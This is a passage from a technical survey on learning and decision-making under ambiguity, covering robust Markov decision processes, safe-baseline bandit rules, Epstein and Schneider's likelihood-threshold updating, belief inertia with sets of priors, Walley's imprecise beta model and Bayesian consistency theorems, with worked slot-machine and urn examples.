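An agent may also face an environment that is hostile in some places and stable in others. *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) studies this problem for decision processes in which each action can move the agent to a new state. The agent knows a range of possible transition probabilities for every action in every state. For some state-action pairs, an adversary can pick new probabilities from the range on each visit. The other pairs have fixed probabilities, and the agent doesn't know which pairs the adversary controls.

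A standard robust agent would treat every state-action pair as hostile. OLRM, the method of Lim and colleagues, at first treats every pair as stable and chooses the policy that looks best on optimistic estimates. Each time it acts, it compares the value of the state it reached with the value it expected. If the total shortfall for a pair becomes too large to be bad luck, it marks the pair as hostile and assumes the worst about it from then on.

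Unlike SAO's checks, this test fails a pair only when its results are worse than expected, so a pair with erratic but better results passes. Lim and colleagues sum up the idea as "if it is not broke, don't fix it". A generous adversary has done the agent no harm, so the agent has no reason to respond.

OLRM's regret is measured against a worst-case policy that knows which pairs are hostile and the true probabilities of all the others. With high probability, its total regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate as for a comparable learner in a fully stable environment. On the two slot machines, if arm 1 were stable at 0.7, the informed policy would pull it, and an OLRM agent would learn to do so too. If arm 1 were hostile, the agent would only have to match what the informed policy can guarantee.

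Lim and colleagues also give an example of a lure that works even though the agent collects the good rewards. In the version they simulated, a safe action earns 0.18 per step. Two risky actions first earn 0.25 per step, and the agent takes each for the same number of steps. The adversary then makes both bad, and the agent takes the first risky action for that many steps again, earning 0.01 per step. The agent averages 0.17 per step over the whole period, less than the 0.18 it would have earned from the safe action.

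A running average would have shown that the first risky action has earned only 0.13 per step. But a learner that assumes every transition has fixed odds combines the results from both risky actions to estimate the value of a state they share, so it values the first one at 0.19 and keeps choosing it. In the simulation, a standard learner of this kind earned less than the informed worst-case policy, while the method with the stability test earned more. The agent that treated everything as hostile did poorly.

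Regret can grow faster when the agent doesn't know where the adversary acts. *Online Learning In Mdps With Partially Adversarial Transitions And Losses* gives methods for episodes in which only certain steps are hostile. When the agent knows that these steps are consecutive, one method's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Another method works without knowledge of which steps are hostile, but its regret grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3.

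### Protecting the safe arm while learning

Exp3 may fall about 310 short of arm 2's total over 10,000 rounds. An agent that can't afford this might want a rule that learns but never does much worse than a chosen safe policy, or baseline. Hu and colleagues designed a rule called DUET for this purpose. It mixes a learning rule with the baseline, giving them equal weight at first, and uses two tests to adjust the mixture:

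- If the learner has fallen too far behind the best fixed choice on the estimated rewards, the agent starts again with less weight on the learner and allows it a larger shortfall.
- If the baseline has fallen behind by more than four times the learner's allowance, the agent doubles the weight on the learner.

The agent therefore gives the learner more weight only after the learner has built up an estimated gain over the baseline that covers most of what it could lose at the higher weight. An adversary could still set up a lure, but it would first have to let the learner make that gain.

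Hu and colleagues prove that DUET's expected shortfall from the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Its regret against the best fixed choice still grows with roughly the square root of the number of rounds when there is an adversary, and with a power of the logarithm of that number when the rewards are stable and one choice is best.

The baseline must sometimes pull every arm, so the robust agent can't use "always pull arm 2" as its baseline. An agent that may lose only a logarithmic amount relative to arm 2 can't check arm 1 often, so it may miss a long period in which arm 1 gives high rewards. Hu and colleagues show that unless the baseline sometimes pulls every arm, the regret against the best choice can be almost proportional to the number of rounds.

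Meeting the condition lowers the guarantee only slightly on these machines. A baseline that pulls arm 1 in 1% of rounds guarantees 0.399 per round instead of 0.4, a difference of 10 wins over 10,000 rounds. However, pulling an arm this rarely slows learning, because the bound for stable rewards is inversely proportional to how often the baseline pulls its rarest arm.

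## Fixed urns, changing urns and what past draws can teach

Exp3 and its successors learn from results without any theory of how the machines work. An agent can also learn while keeping the worst-case rule, if it separates what stays the same from what may change between rounds. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) builds a model on that separation and motivates it with bets on three kinds of urn.

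### Three urns

Every urn holds five balls, each black or white. A fair coin toss decides the colour of one of them, the "coin ball", and the agent doesn't see how the coin landed. The cases differ in what the agent knows about the other four balls:

- Known odds: Two of the other balls are black and two are white. The agent returns each ball to the urn after drawing it.
- Fixed urn: At least one of the other balls is black and at least one is white, and the agent knows nothing more about them. It again returns each ball.
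- Changing urns: The coin ball keeps its colour throughout, but a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw. The only rule is to include at least one of each colour, and no administrator knows what happened earlier.

A bet on black pays 1 if the next ball is black. The table gives the bet's value under the worst-case rule for an agent that allows every urn composition consistent with its information and uses a likelihood threshold of 0.1.

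| Record so far | Known odds | Fixed urn | Changing urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One black ball | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Very many draws, 60% black | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Before any draws, the fixed and changing urns look the same, and the agent prefers an urn with known odds to either, as in Ellsberg's experiment. Epstein and Schneider argue that after one black ball from each, the agent should prefer the fixed urn to the changing urns, because the next ball will come from the same fixed urn, whereas a new administrator may put more white balls in the next changing urn.

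After a long record, the agent no longer prefers a bet with known odds to a bet on the fixed urn. If 60% of the draws from the fixed urn were black, three of its five balls are almost certainly black, whatever the agent believed at the start. From the same record on the changing urns, the agent can learn only that the coin ball is black. The next administrator may still include just one other black ball, so the worst-case probability is 0.4 for a bet on black and 0.2 for a bet on white, compared with about 0.6 and 0.4 for the fixed urn.

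A Bayesian might treat one, two and three black balls among the other four as equally likely, and treat each administrator's choice as independent of the rest. It would then value the long-run bet at 0.6 in all three cases, and would never pay extra for known odds. It would agree that one black ball is better news about the fixed urn, where its estimate rises to 0.57, than about the changing urns, where its estimate rises to 0.52.

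### Separating what can be learned from what can't

Epstein and Schneider's model has four parts:

- Θ is the set of possible values of a parameter θ that stays the same in every round. The agent tries to learn θ.
- M₀ is a set of priors over θ.
- L is a set of likelihoods. A likelihood ℓ gives the probability of each result for each value of θ, and any member of L may apply in any round. The agent doesn't try to learn which one will apply next.
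- α is the likelihood threshold, a number above 0 and at most 1.

For the fixed urn, θ is the whole composition. There is only one likelihood, and all the ambiguity is in the priors. For the changing urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball. There is only one prior, which gives each colour probability one half, and all the ambiguity is in the likelihoods.

After t draws, the agent considers every "theory" of how the record came about. A theory combines a prior μ₀ with a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past round. The agent keeps a theory if it gave the record s₁, …, s_t at least α times the probability that the best theory did:

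$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\max_{\tilde\mu_0,\,\tilde\ell}\int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\tilde\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\,d\tilde\mu_0(\theta)$$

It then applies Bayes' rule to each theory it has kept, which gives a set of posteriors M_t. Its beliefs about the next draw combine every posterior in that set with every likelihood in L:

$$P_t=\left\{\int \ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\,d\mu_t(\theta)\;:\;\mu_t\in M_t,\;\ell\in L\right\}$$

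The agent may therefore reject some theories about the earlier urns as far-fetched, but it still assumes the next administrator could do anything within the rules. It repeats the test after every draw, so a discarded theory can return if later results fit it better.

Epstein and Schneider work out an example with the changing urns. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with α = 0.1 puts the probability that the coin ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit comes from the theory that all five administrators included three black balls. Black draws would then be expected, so the two white draws suggest that the coin ball is white. If every administrator had instead included only one black ball, the three black draws would raise the probability of a black coin ball to about 0.82. The agent's upper limit is slightly lower because that theory fits the record only about 9% as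 well as the best one, just short of the 10% needed to pass the test.

The agent started with a single probability of one half, so the draws have created ambiguity about the coin ball. With α = 0.001, the range widens further between the fifth and twentieth draws if the share of black balls stays at 60%. A longer record can support more extreme explanations, but eventually the test rejects enough of them for the range to narrow. After 30 black balls in 50 draws, the best explanation with a black coin ball fits about 18 times as well as the best one with a white coin ball.

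Their long-run theorem covers any finite set of parameter values. Suppose the share of each result settles down, and one value, θ*, explains those shares better than any other when each value is paired with its most favourable likelihoods. Suppose also that at least one prior gives θ* a positive probability, and that every prior that does so gives it at least some fixed positive probability. Then every posterior that survives the test converges to certainty about θ*, and the agent's beliefs about the next draw approach the full range of likelihoods for θ*.

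For the changing urns, θ* is a black coin ball if more than half the draws are black, and a white one if fewer than half are. The theorem doesn't apply if exactly half are black. As long as α is above zero, its value affects only how fast the agent learns. If α were zero, the agent would never rule out that the coin ball is white and that every administrator happened to include three black balls.

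Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model doesn't specify how an agent should decide what belongs in Θ and what belongs in L. They point out that the standard Bayesian model involves the same choice in an extreme form, since it treats everything about the process as learnable. They also have no axioms that single out their learning rule, so they defend it as a plausible description of how a careful person would reason. Aryal and colleagues chose the opposite extreme for their slot machines by putting everything in L, which left nothing to learn.

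### When different priors come to agree

The economist Massimo Marinacci had already shown in 2002 that ambiguity about a fixed urn can disappear without any threshold. Suppose an agent draws repeatedly from the same urn, returns the ball each time and updates each of its priors separately. If every prior gives the true composition a positive probability, all the posteriors converge to that composition.

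Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, give an example in which an agent believes that either one or two of the three balls in an urn are white. The agent's first prior makes these equally likely, and its second gives two white balls a probability of three quarters. At the start, the chance of drawing white is 0.50 under the first prior and 0.58 under the second. After four white balls in six draws, the figures are 0.60 and 0.64. After 20 white balls in 30 draws, both are about 0.67, and the difference is too small to matter.

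The priors converge because the data favour one composition so strongly that the starting weights stop mattering. Marinacci and Massari prove that this can happen even if the agent's assumptions are wrong. If the true chance of white is 0.6, which no three-ball urn can produce, the priors still converge on two white balls, because that composition fits best. They also converge if someone secretly swaps the urns so that the draws repeat the pattern white, white, red. In both cases the ambiguity disappears and the agent becomes confident in a false account of the draws.

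Ambiguity persists if the data never consistently favour one model. If white and red balls strictly alternate, the models with one white ball and two white balls explain the record equally well after every even number of draws, so the two priors return to 0.50 and 0.58. Massari and Newton (2020), in *When does ambiguity fade away?*, note that when the list of possible models is finite, long-run ambiguity can occur only if the true model is missing from it. They show that it can't occur at all if the list is rich enough.

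If each prior in a set is certain of a different value, the set fails Marinacci's condition and never narrows under prior-by-prior updating. With Epstein and Schneider's threshold, the agent can still learn, because it can discard a prior even if updating doesn't change it.

### The slot machines with a fixed arm

Suppose arm 1 now has a fixed but unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Each member of the agent's set assigns probability 1 to one value in that range. Arm 2 still guarantees 0.4. The agent uses α = 0.1 and watches trial plays of arm 1.

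To move to arm 1, it must reject 0.4 and everything below. If arm 1 wins 70% of the time, the best explanation is a probability of 0.7. Over n plays, the likelihood of 0.4 relative to that of 0.7 is:

$$\left[\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{0.7}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{0.3}\right]^{n}\approx 0.832^{\,n}$$

This falls below 0.1 after about 13 plays. With whole numbers of wins, nine in 13 plays give a ratio of 0.104, just above the threshold, and ten in 14 give 0.059, so the agent switches. With α = 0.01 it would need about 26 plays, and with α = 0.001 about 38.

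When each prior puts all its probability on a single value, the procedure is a classical likelihood-ratio test. Epstein and Schneider match α = 0.15 to the conventional 5% significance level in their application to investors, and α = 0.1 corresponds to about 3%.

After ten wins in 14, a Bayesian with uniform priors over both arms' ranges would expect about 0.6 from each arm, so it would be nearly indifferent between them. The robust agent is also near indifference at this point, but because it compares the lowest values it still considers possible.

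The agent's original set includes an arm that pays 0.3 in every round, so under that set the agent should still never switch. Epstein and Schneider's agent judges plans by working backwards from the beliefs it would hold after each record. Its beliefs after ten wins in 14 would contain no value as low as 0.4, so it plans from the start to switch if it sees that record, and later does so. This makes it dynamically consistent, but only because its set of models for the whole game no longer includes an arm that always pays 0.3.

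Someone who wanted the original guarantee could object that the agent has stopped protecting it. If the arm is fixed, the agent loses very little, as with the earlier policy of committing after 20 trials. The loss is at most about 0.03 wins on average over 100 rounds.

The agent loses more if it wrongly thinks that arm 1 is fixed. Suppose it sees 20 trials with 70% wins, and arm 1 then drops to 0.3. After about six rounds at the lower rate, the agent again considers 0.4 possible and returns to arm 2. If it had first seen 100 trials with 70% wins, it would need about 137 rounds at the lower rate to switch and would lose about 14 wins relative to arm 2's guarantee. The more evidence the agent has gathered about arm 1, the longer it takes to notice a change.

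An agent can also treat arm 1's probability as partly fixed and partly changing. Suppose the probability is a fixed value plus a shift of up to d in either direction, which may change every round, and the total always lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The fixed value can then be at most 0.7 − d. Even if the agent becomes convinced of that value after a long record, its worst case for the next round is 0.7 − 2d, which is above 0.4 only if d is less than 0.15. If d is larger, the agent will stay with arm 2 whatever the record. At d = 0.2, the fixed value must be 0.5, so the agent has nothing to learn and behaves just like the one in the experiment.

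### What a strict threshold does

At α = 1, the agent keeps only the theories that fit best, which is maximum likelihood updating. On the fixed arm, a single win makes 0.7 the best-fitting value, so the agent values arm 1 at 0.7 and switches to it. A Bayesian with uniform priors would be more cautious, expecting only 0.53 from arm 1 after one win and staying with arm 2.

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, shows that this can happen even with a threshold below 1. Each of his urns contains one black ball, one white ball and a third ball of unknown colour. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the risky urn. In the ambiguous urn, the robust agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible for the third ball being black. Before any draws, the agent values a bet on black at 1/2 for the risky urn and 1/3 for the ambiguous one.

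Now suppose we draw one black ball from each urn. For the risky urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises to 2/3, and the probability of black on the next draw is 5/9, or about 0.56. A Bayesian who started with even odds would assign the same probability to drawing black next from the ambiguous urn.

The robust agent in Heyen's example uses α = 4/5. The best-fitting prior gave a second black ball a probability of 1, and the agent discards every prior that gave it a probability below 3/5. After updating, the lowest remaining probability of a second black ball is 3/4, so the chance of black on the next draw is at least 7/12, or about 0.58. The agent preferred the risky urn before updating and now prefers the ambiguous one, although both urns produced the same evidence.

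Heyen traces the reversal to the extreme priors in a wide set. An agent that initially allowed only probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 that the third ball is black would start out less pessimistic, valuing the ambiguous bet at 5/12 instead of 1/3. After one black draw, its worst case would be 11/21, or about 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the agent with the wider set. The wider set includes the most optimistic prior, which fits a black draw best, and moderate priors are rejected because they fit too poorly by comparison.

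In this example, any α below 3/4 prevents the reversal after one draw. Heyen proves that the underlying problem remains for every α above zero, because some urn and some run of draws will make the robust agent discard the uniform prior. Discarding that prior doesn't always reverse the agent's bets. With three balls and even starting odds, the robust agent can overtake the Bayesian only if α is above 1/2, however many black balls are drawn.

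If the Bayesian starts with uneven odds, a much lower threshold can produce the reversal. Suppose the Bayesian gives the third ball only a 5% chance of being black, and the robust agent again allows every probability but uses α = 0.1. At first, the robust agent values the bet on black at 0.33, slightly below the Bayesian's 0.35. After five black balls in a row, the robust agent values it at 0.57 and the Bayesian at 0.54.

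Heyen suggests prior-by-prior updating instead, with no priors that express certainty in the starting set. This would satisfy Marinacci's condition, and a wider set would stay wider after any evidence. But the agent must then rule out some priors at the start, and how fast it learns depends on how close to certainty the remaining priors can be. *Learning under ambiguity* (Ngangoue, 2021) reports an experiment on how people value an asset with ambiguous payoffs, in which 54% of subjects gave prices consistent with prior-by-prior updating.

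### Ambiguity that data don't remove

In some models, ambiguity persists even with one fixed urn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) uses a different plausibility test, based on the average log-likelihood under each prior. A "stubbornness" parameter sets how far a prior may fall short of the best one and still be kept. The more stubborn the agent, the more ambiguity remains in the long run. The model is meant to describe people who keep violating the Bayesian axioms even after they have had a chance to learn.

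Zimper (2011), in *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?*, studies agents whose beliefs are a weighted average of an ordinary probability and an ambiguous part. Under three common updating rules, including a version of full Bayesian updating, the weight on the ambiguous part grows as data accumulate. This happens because any particular long record is very unlikely in advance, and these rules reduce the weight on the ordinary probability after an unlikely observation.

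Suppose such an agent puts 1% of its weight on the ambiguous part and then sees ten tosses of a coin that is fair under its model. The exact sequence it sees had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under that model. Full Bayesian updating raises the ambiguous weight to about 91%, even if the tosses came out five heads and five tails. This seems a poor rule for learning, since an ordinary record destroys the agent's confidence. Under a fourth rule, the ambiguity disappears after a single observation, which seems just as extreme.

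People seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Learning under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025) let subjects see different numbers of draws from an urn before betting on it. They measured beliefs separately from attitudes and found that sampling moved people towards treating ambiguous bets like ordinary ones.

### Deciding whether to look at all

All of these results assume that the agent sees the draws at no cost to itself, like the 14 trial plays of arm 1.

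Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, ask when a robust agent should pay for evidence. The agent can bet on an urn that is half red and half blue, or on either colour from an urn whose share of red is either 1/2 + b or 1/2 − b. It thinks the probability that the urn favours red lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, so a larger ε means more ambiguity. Before betting, it may watch a noisy signal of the urn's bias for as long as it likes, at a cost of c per unit of time. With noise of size σ, it refuses to watch at all exactly when (1 + ε)/2 is at least r, where r solves:

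$$2\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{1-r}=\frac{2b^3}{c\,\sigma^2}$$

In the numerical example, b is 1/8, c is 0.01 and σ is 1, which puts the cut-off at ε = 0.0488. An agent with ε = 0.05, whose probabilities range only from 0.475 to 0.525, bets on the known urn immediately. With ε = 0.04, it would watch for 0.61 units of time on average if the signal had no real trend, almost exactly as long as a Bayesian with even odds. Raising ε slightly therefore hardly changes how long the agent watches, until ε reaches the cut-off and the agent doesn't watch at all.

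Epstein and Ji give two reasons why, above the cut-off, no amount of watching seems worth the cost to the agent. The agent plans for the least informative signals it considers possible, so it expects to wait longer for a clear answer. It also needs stronger evidence before it will bet on the ambiguous urn, so a short look is worthless. An agent that does start watching never goes back to the known urn. It is certain that the ambiguous urn is biased one way or the other, so it treats a balanced signal as noise and keeps watching.

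They find a similar effect when an agent must choose between two statistical hypotheses that are equally bad to get wrong. If every Bayesian whose prior is in the agent's set would stop collecting data and accept the same hypothesis, the agent should too. But the agent may also stop when all of those Bayesians would continue. It expects less from further data than any of them does because, unlike them, it is unsure how informative the next observation is likely to be.

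## A coin of unknown bias and the Bayesian objection

Even free evidence can be useless to a robust agent if its set of priors is too wide. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is somewhere from 0 to 1. The agent therefore admits every prior over the bias. Each prior's forecast for the next toss is the average bias under that prior, and at the start these forecasts cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

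Many of these priors behave like a record of earlier tosses. A beta prior with parameters α and β works as if the agent had already seen α heads and β tails. After h heads in n real tosses, its forecast is:

$$\frac{\alpha+h}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

The coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and the agent updates each prior separately. With α = 7,600 and β = 400, the forecast falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. Under other priors it moves even less, so the forecasts still come as close to 0 and to 1 as they did before the tosses. In the worst case, a bet that pays 100 dollars on heads is therefore still worth nothing.

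Philosophers call this belief inertia. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives an example in which either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one in ten is. An agent with no further information lets the probability of "all green" be anything from 0 to 1. Each green marble drawn multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. After twenty in a row, which would convince almost anyone, a probability that started at one in 10²⁰ has only reached one half. Rinard shows that the range is still 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles. A robust agent would therefore still pay at most 10 dollars for a bet that pays 100 if the next marble is green, while a Bayesian who started with even odds would pay about 92 after seeing one green marble.

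Every prior strictly between 0 and 1 eventually reaches the truth, as in Marinacci's result about fixed urns. But there is no limit on how long this can take, so at any given moment some priors have barely moved.

### Is it a mistake to learn nothing?

James M. Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of priors, accepted this result for the coin in 2010. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* quotes him as writing, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Learning requires some view about how data should change one's beliefs, and Joyce thinks a person who knows nothing about the coin has no such view.

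This is plausible for a strange coin, but Vallinder argues that it can't be limited to such cases. Joyce wants the set to contain every prior compatible with the evidence. Before there is any evidence, that includes almost every prior, so an agent who starts with no evidence has a range of 0 to 1 for almost any claim about the world. The agent can't work out a coin's bias from its shape without first knowing that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference, and people know this only from experience. Asking an expert doesn't help either, because the agent has the same trouble establishing who is an expert.

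Rinard thinks the mistake is to suppose that a lack of evidence places no limits on the set of priors. Someone who knows that one urn holds only green marbles, and knows nothing about a mystery urn, should be more confident of drawing green from the first. Every prior in the set must then put the chance of drawing green from the mystery urn below 1. The same comparison with an urn of a million marbles, all green except one, lowers that limit slightly. A forecast is an average over everything the urn might contain, so the set can leave out such high forecasts and still allow that the mystery urn might be all green.

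Rinard's argument removes the most extreme forecasts, but the agent still doesn't learn. Joyce had mentioned, without endorsing it, a similar repair that admits only priors whose starting forecast lies within set limits and that give some probability to every interval of biases. Vallinder proves that the range of forecasts then never becomes narrower than it was at the start. Suppose the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. A beta prior with α = 23,990 and β = 6,010 meets both conditions, and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses lower its forecast from just under 0.80 to 0.79.

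Vallinder suggests that the agent could learn if it kept only beta priors in which α and β differ by at most some fixed factor. This can't be right, because the stubborn prior in the last example meets that condition with a factor of four. Limiting the ratio of α to β only limits the starting forecast. The agent has to limit the sum α + β, which determines how many tosses it takes to shift the prior.

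### Sets that do learn

The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise beta model fixes that sum at a number s and allows every split between α and β. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the resulting range of forecasts after h heads in n tosses:

$$\frac{h}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{h+s}{n+s}$$

This in effect adds s imaginary tosses to the record, all tails for the lower limit and all heads for the upper one. With s = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the range is 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75.

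| Record | Every prior admitted | Imprecise beta model, s = 2 | Bayesian with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0 to 1 | 0.333 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0 to 1 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.696 |

Both sets start with a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss, but only Walley's narrows, because it includes an assumption about how tosses are related. With s = 2, every prior in it gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses will match, compared with 1/2 for a coin known to be fair. The agent has no idea whether the first toss will be heads, but it is fairly confident that the second will match it. So Joyce was right that learning requires a prior view of what the data would mean, and Walley's model supplies one.

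On a slot machine with a fixed rate, this agent learns fast. After two wins in two plays on the other arm, its lower limit is 2/4, so it would leave an arm that guarantees 0.4. The agent with a likelihood threshold of 0.1 needed ten wins in 14 plays. That agent guarded against the lowest rate it still thought possible. The imprecise beta model instead uses the average rate under a pessimistic prior, which still spreads its probability over many rates.

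The result depends on s. As s approaches 0, a single head makes the agent certain of heads, and as s grows without limit, the agent learns nothing. Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2, partly because of how the model compares with classical statistical tests. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten and someone asks whether it favours heads. The usual test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this extreme, which is 56/1024 if the tosser planned ten tosses and 20/1024 if they planned to stop at the second tail. With s = 1, the model puts the probability that the coin doesn't favour heads between 11/1024 and 56/1024, a range that includes both values.

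Choosing s this way does not establish which priors are believable. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, states that the set is meant to give the method good properties and that no prior in it need be plausible. Walley also studies sets in which all the priors share a part, which prevents any of them from being too sure of a wrong bias. For example, if each prior puts 49% of its weight on a uniform distribution over the bias and the other 51% on any distribution, the forecasts start between about 0.25 and 0.75, and after 7 heads in 10 tosses they lie between about 0.57 and 0.78.

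*Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) shows that in the imprecise beta model and its extension to more than two outcomes, any chance of misreading each outcome returns the range for the next toss to 0 to 1 and keeps it there. This happens because the set includes priors so nearly certain of heads that every tail counts as a misreading. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% chance of error, the forecast rises steeply to 1 only for priors that started above 0.99999. The agent could leave those priors out, but it would again be choosing its set in order to learn. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) defends sets of priors on the grounds that a large class of them avoids inertia, which is true, but someone still has to choose from that class.

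### Keeping the beliefs one is surest of

The agent can also start with a very wide set of priors and discard some later. Vallinder considers a rule that drops any prior that gave the latest evidence less than a fixed probability. Under that rule, the order of the evidence can change the result, and the agent may end up with no priors. Epstein and Schneider's likelihood threshold avoids both problems because it compares each theory's likelihood on all the evidence with that of the best theory.

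*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill 2019) develops a more general rule for agents that are surer of some beliefs than of others. Suppose someone thinks that a coin is fair and that its bias never changes, but it then lands heads 75 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin would land heads at least that often in about one in 3.5 million runs of 100 tosses. The person can put the result down to luck, conclude that the coin was never fair, or conclude that it was biased during these tosses and may be fair on the next. If the person has a single prior that allows only a fair coin with a constant bias, Bayes' rule forces them to put the result down to luck.

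In Hill's model, the agent holds nested sets of priors. The smallest contains only the steady, fair coin, a larger one contains steady coins of every bias, and the largest also allows the bias to change after the hundredth toss. At each level, the agent keeps the priors that gave the record at least some minimum probability, and drops the level if none did. In Hill's example, no prior in the smallest set survives, but steady biases between about 0.70 and 0.80 survive in the middle set. So this agent stops believing that the coin is fair but still believes that it is steady. An agent surer of fairness than of steadiness would arrange the sets differently and conclude that the coin had changed.

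The agent uses a larger set for more important decisions, so it might accept a small bet on heads and refuse a large one on the same evidence. This seems close to how careful people behave, although the agent now has to choose several sets and a minimum probability for each.

The philosopher Sarah Moss proposes a different repair, in which the rules of rational belief apply to the set of priors as a whole and need not hold for each prior separately. Such a rule could require the range to narrow after many tosses even if each prior is acceptable on its own.

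### What a single prior can promise

A Bayesian would say that a single prior does the same thing automatically, without all this machinery. With a uniform prior over the bias, the forecast after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This forecast always lies inside the imprecise beta model's range for s = 2, and it converges to the true bias.

Two theorems generalise this promise. In 1949, Joseph Doob proved a result about posterior consistency, which means that a Bayesian's beliefs close in on the true model as data accumulate. If the data are independent draws from one of the agent's models, and different models predict different data, the posterior concentrates on the true model unless that model belongs to an excluded set with zero total prior probability. For the coin, the posterior concentrates on the true bias if the prior gives some probability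 to every interval of biases. A prior that is certain of 0.5 also satisfies the theorem, but the excluded set then contains every other bias.

So the theorem guarantees only that Bayesians expect to succeed, not that they will. The philosopher Gordon Belot turned this into an objection in 2013. Weatherson (2016) explains in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* that Bayesians must be certain in advance that they will solve some problems that no method seems likely to solve. Weatherson argues that the objection doesn't extend neatly to agents with sets of priors.

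David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the other theorem in 1962. It gives a condition under which opinions merge, meaning that forecasts that start far apart end up agreeing about the whole future. The condition is that any event the agent gives zero probability really has zero probability. Any prior that gives the true model positive probability, however small, satisfies this. A uniform prior over the bias doesn't, because it gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.7, but its forecasts for the next toss still converge. Two Bayesians who both give positive probability density to every bias will come to agree about all future tosses.

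*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory behind Aryal and colleagues' robust agent, points out that this kind of convergence holds only for the policy the agent follows. A Bayesian who never pulls arm 1 may be wrong about it forever. The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts of what the agent will see, but an agent with accurate forecasts can still miss a much better option.

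### The prior behind a worst-case choice

The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that worst-case choices and Bayesian choices are closely related. If the agent may randomise, and its set of priors C is closed and convex, then under fairly general conditions:

$$\max_{a}\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]\;=\;\min_{P\in C}\max_{a}\mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

On the right-hand side, an imaginary opponent picks a prior that leaves a Bayesian as badly off as possible, given that the Bayesian knows the prior and chooses the best response to it. This prior is called least favourable. The robust agent's choice is one of the best responses to it, so an observer can't tell the robust agent from a Bayesian who holds that prior.

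For the two slot machines in Aryal and colleagues' experiment, one least favourable prior is certainty that arm 1 pays with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with probability 0.4 in every round. A Bayesian with this prior also pulls arm 2 forever. If the two probabilities must add up to 1.1, then under the least favourable prior both arms pay 0.55 on average. A Bayesian is then indifferent between the arms, which is why the theorem establishes only that the robust agent's coin toss is one of the best responses.

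This lets the Bayesian object more sharply that the least favourable prior comes from the payoffs and has little to do with what anyone believes. Suppose the urn has 100 balls, of which between 40 and 60 are red and the rest are black. Given a choice between 45 dollars and a bet that pays 100 dollars if a red ball is drawn, the robust agent takes the 45 dollars, as would a Bayesian who thinks at most 45% of the balls are red. It also takes the 45 dollars over the same bet on black, as would a Bayesian who thinks at most 45% are black, but nobody could believe both about the same urn.

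According to the objection, the agent would do better to spread one prior over its whole set and let the evidence decide, as the Bayesian who put 1% on a steady 0.7 did after 42 wins in 60 plays. A defender of the worst-case rule can answer that the least favourable prior is a way of calculating a guarantee, not a belief, and that different bets need protecting against different dangers. That is a good answer for someone who needs the guarantee, but it doesn't address Gilboa and Marinacci's complaint about paranoia when the agent merely lacks a prior.

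### When no model is true

The stronger reply is that the Bayesian theorems assume the agent's models include the truth. If the models don't include it, the prior is misspecified, and a Bayesian can become confident in something false, as Marinacci and Massari's agent did with its three-ball urns.

How much this matters depends on the case. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule settles on a forecast of 1/2, which misses the pattern but gets the frequency right. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also considers a coin whose runs double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the run of 16 heads, there have been 21 heads in 31 tosses, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at 2/3, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. The forecast swings between about 2/3 and 1/3 forever and is most wrong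 at the start of each run. Even so, a bad model need not lead to bad decisions, since someone who always bet on the likelier side would win about two-thirds of the time.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 where the posterior goes when the data are independent draws from a distribution outside the agent's set of models. It concentrates on the models closest to the truth, where the distance from a true chance of heads q to a model with chance θ is:

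$$q\ln\frac{q}{\theta}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\theta}$$

Suppose a Bayesian considers only two possible biases towards heads, 0.7 and 0.3, and starts with even odds between them. The true bias is 0.6, so both are false, but 0.7 is nearer. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian favours 0.7 by about 23 million to one.

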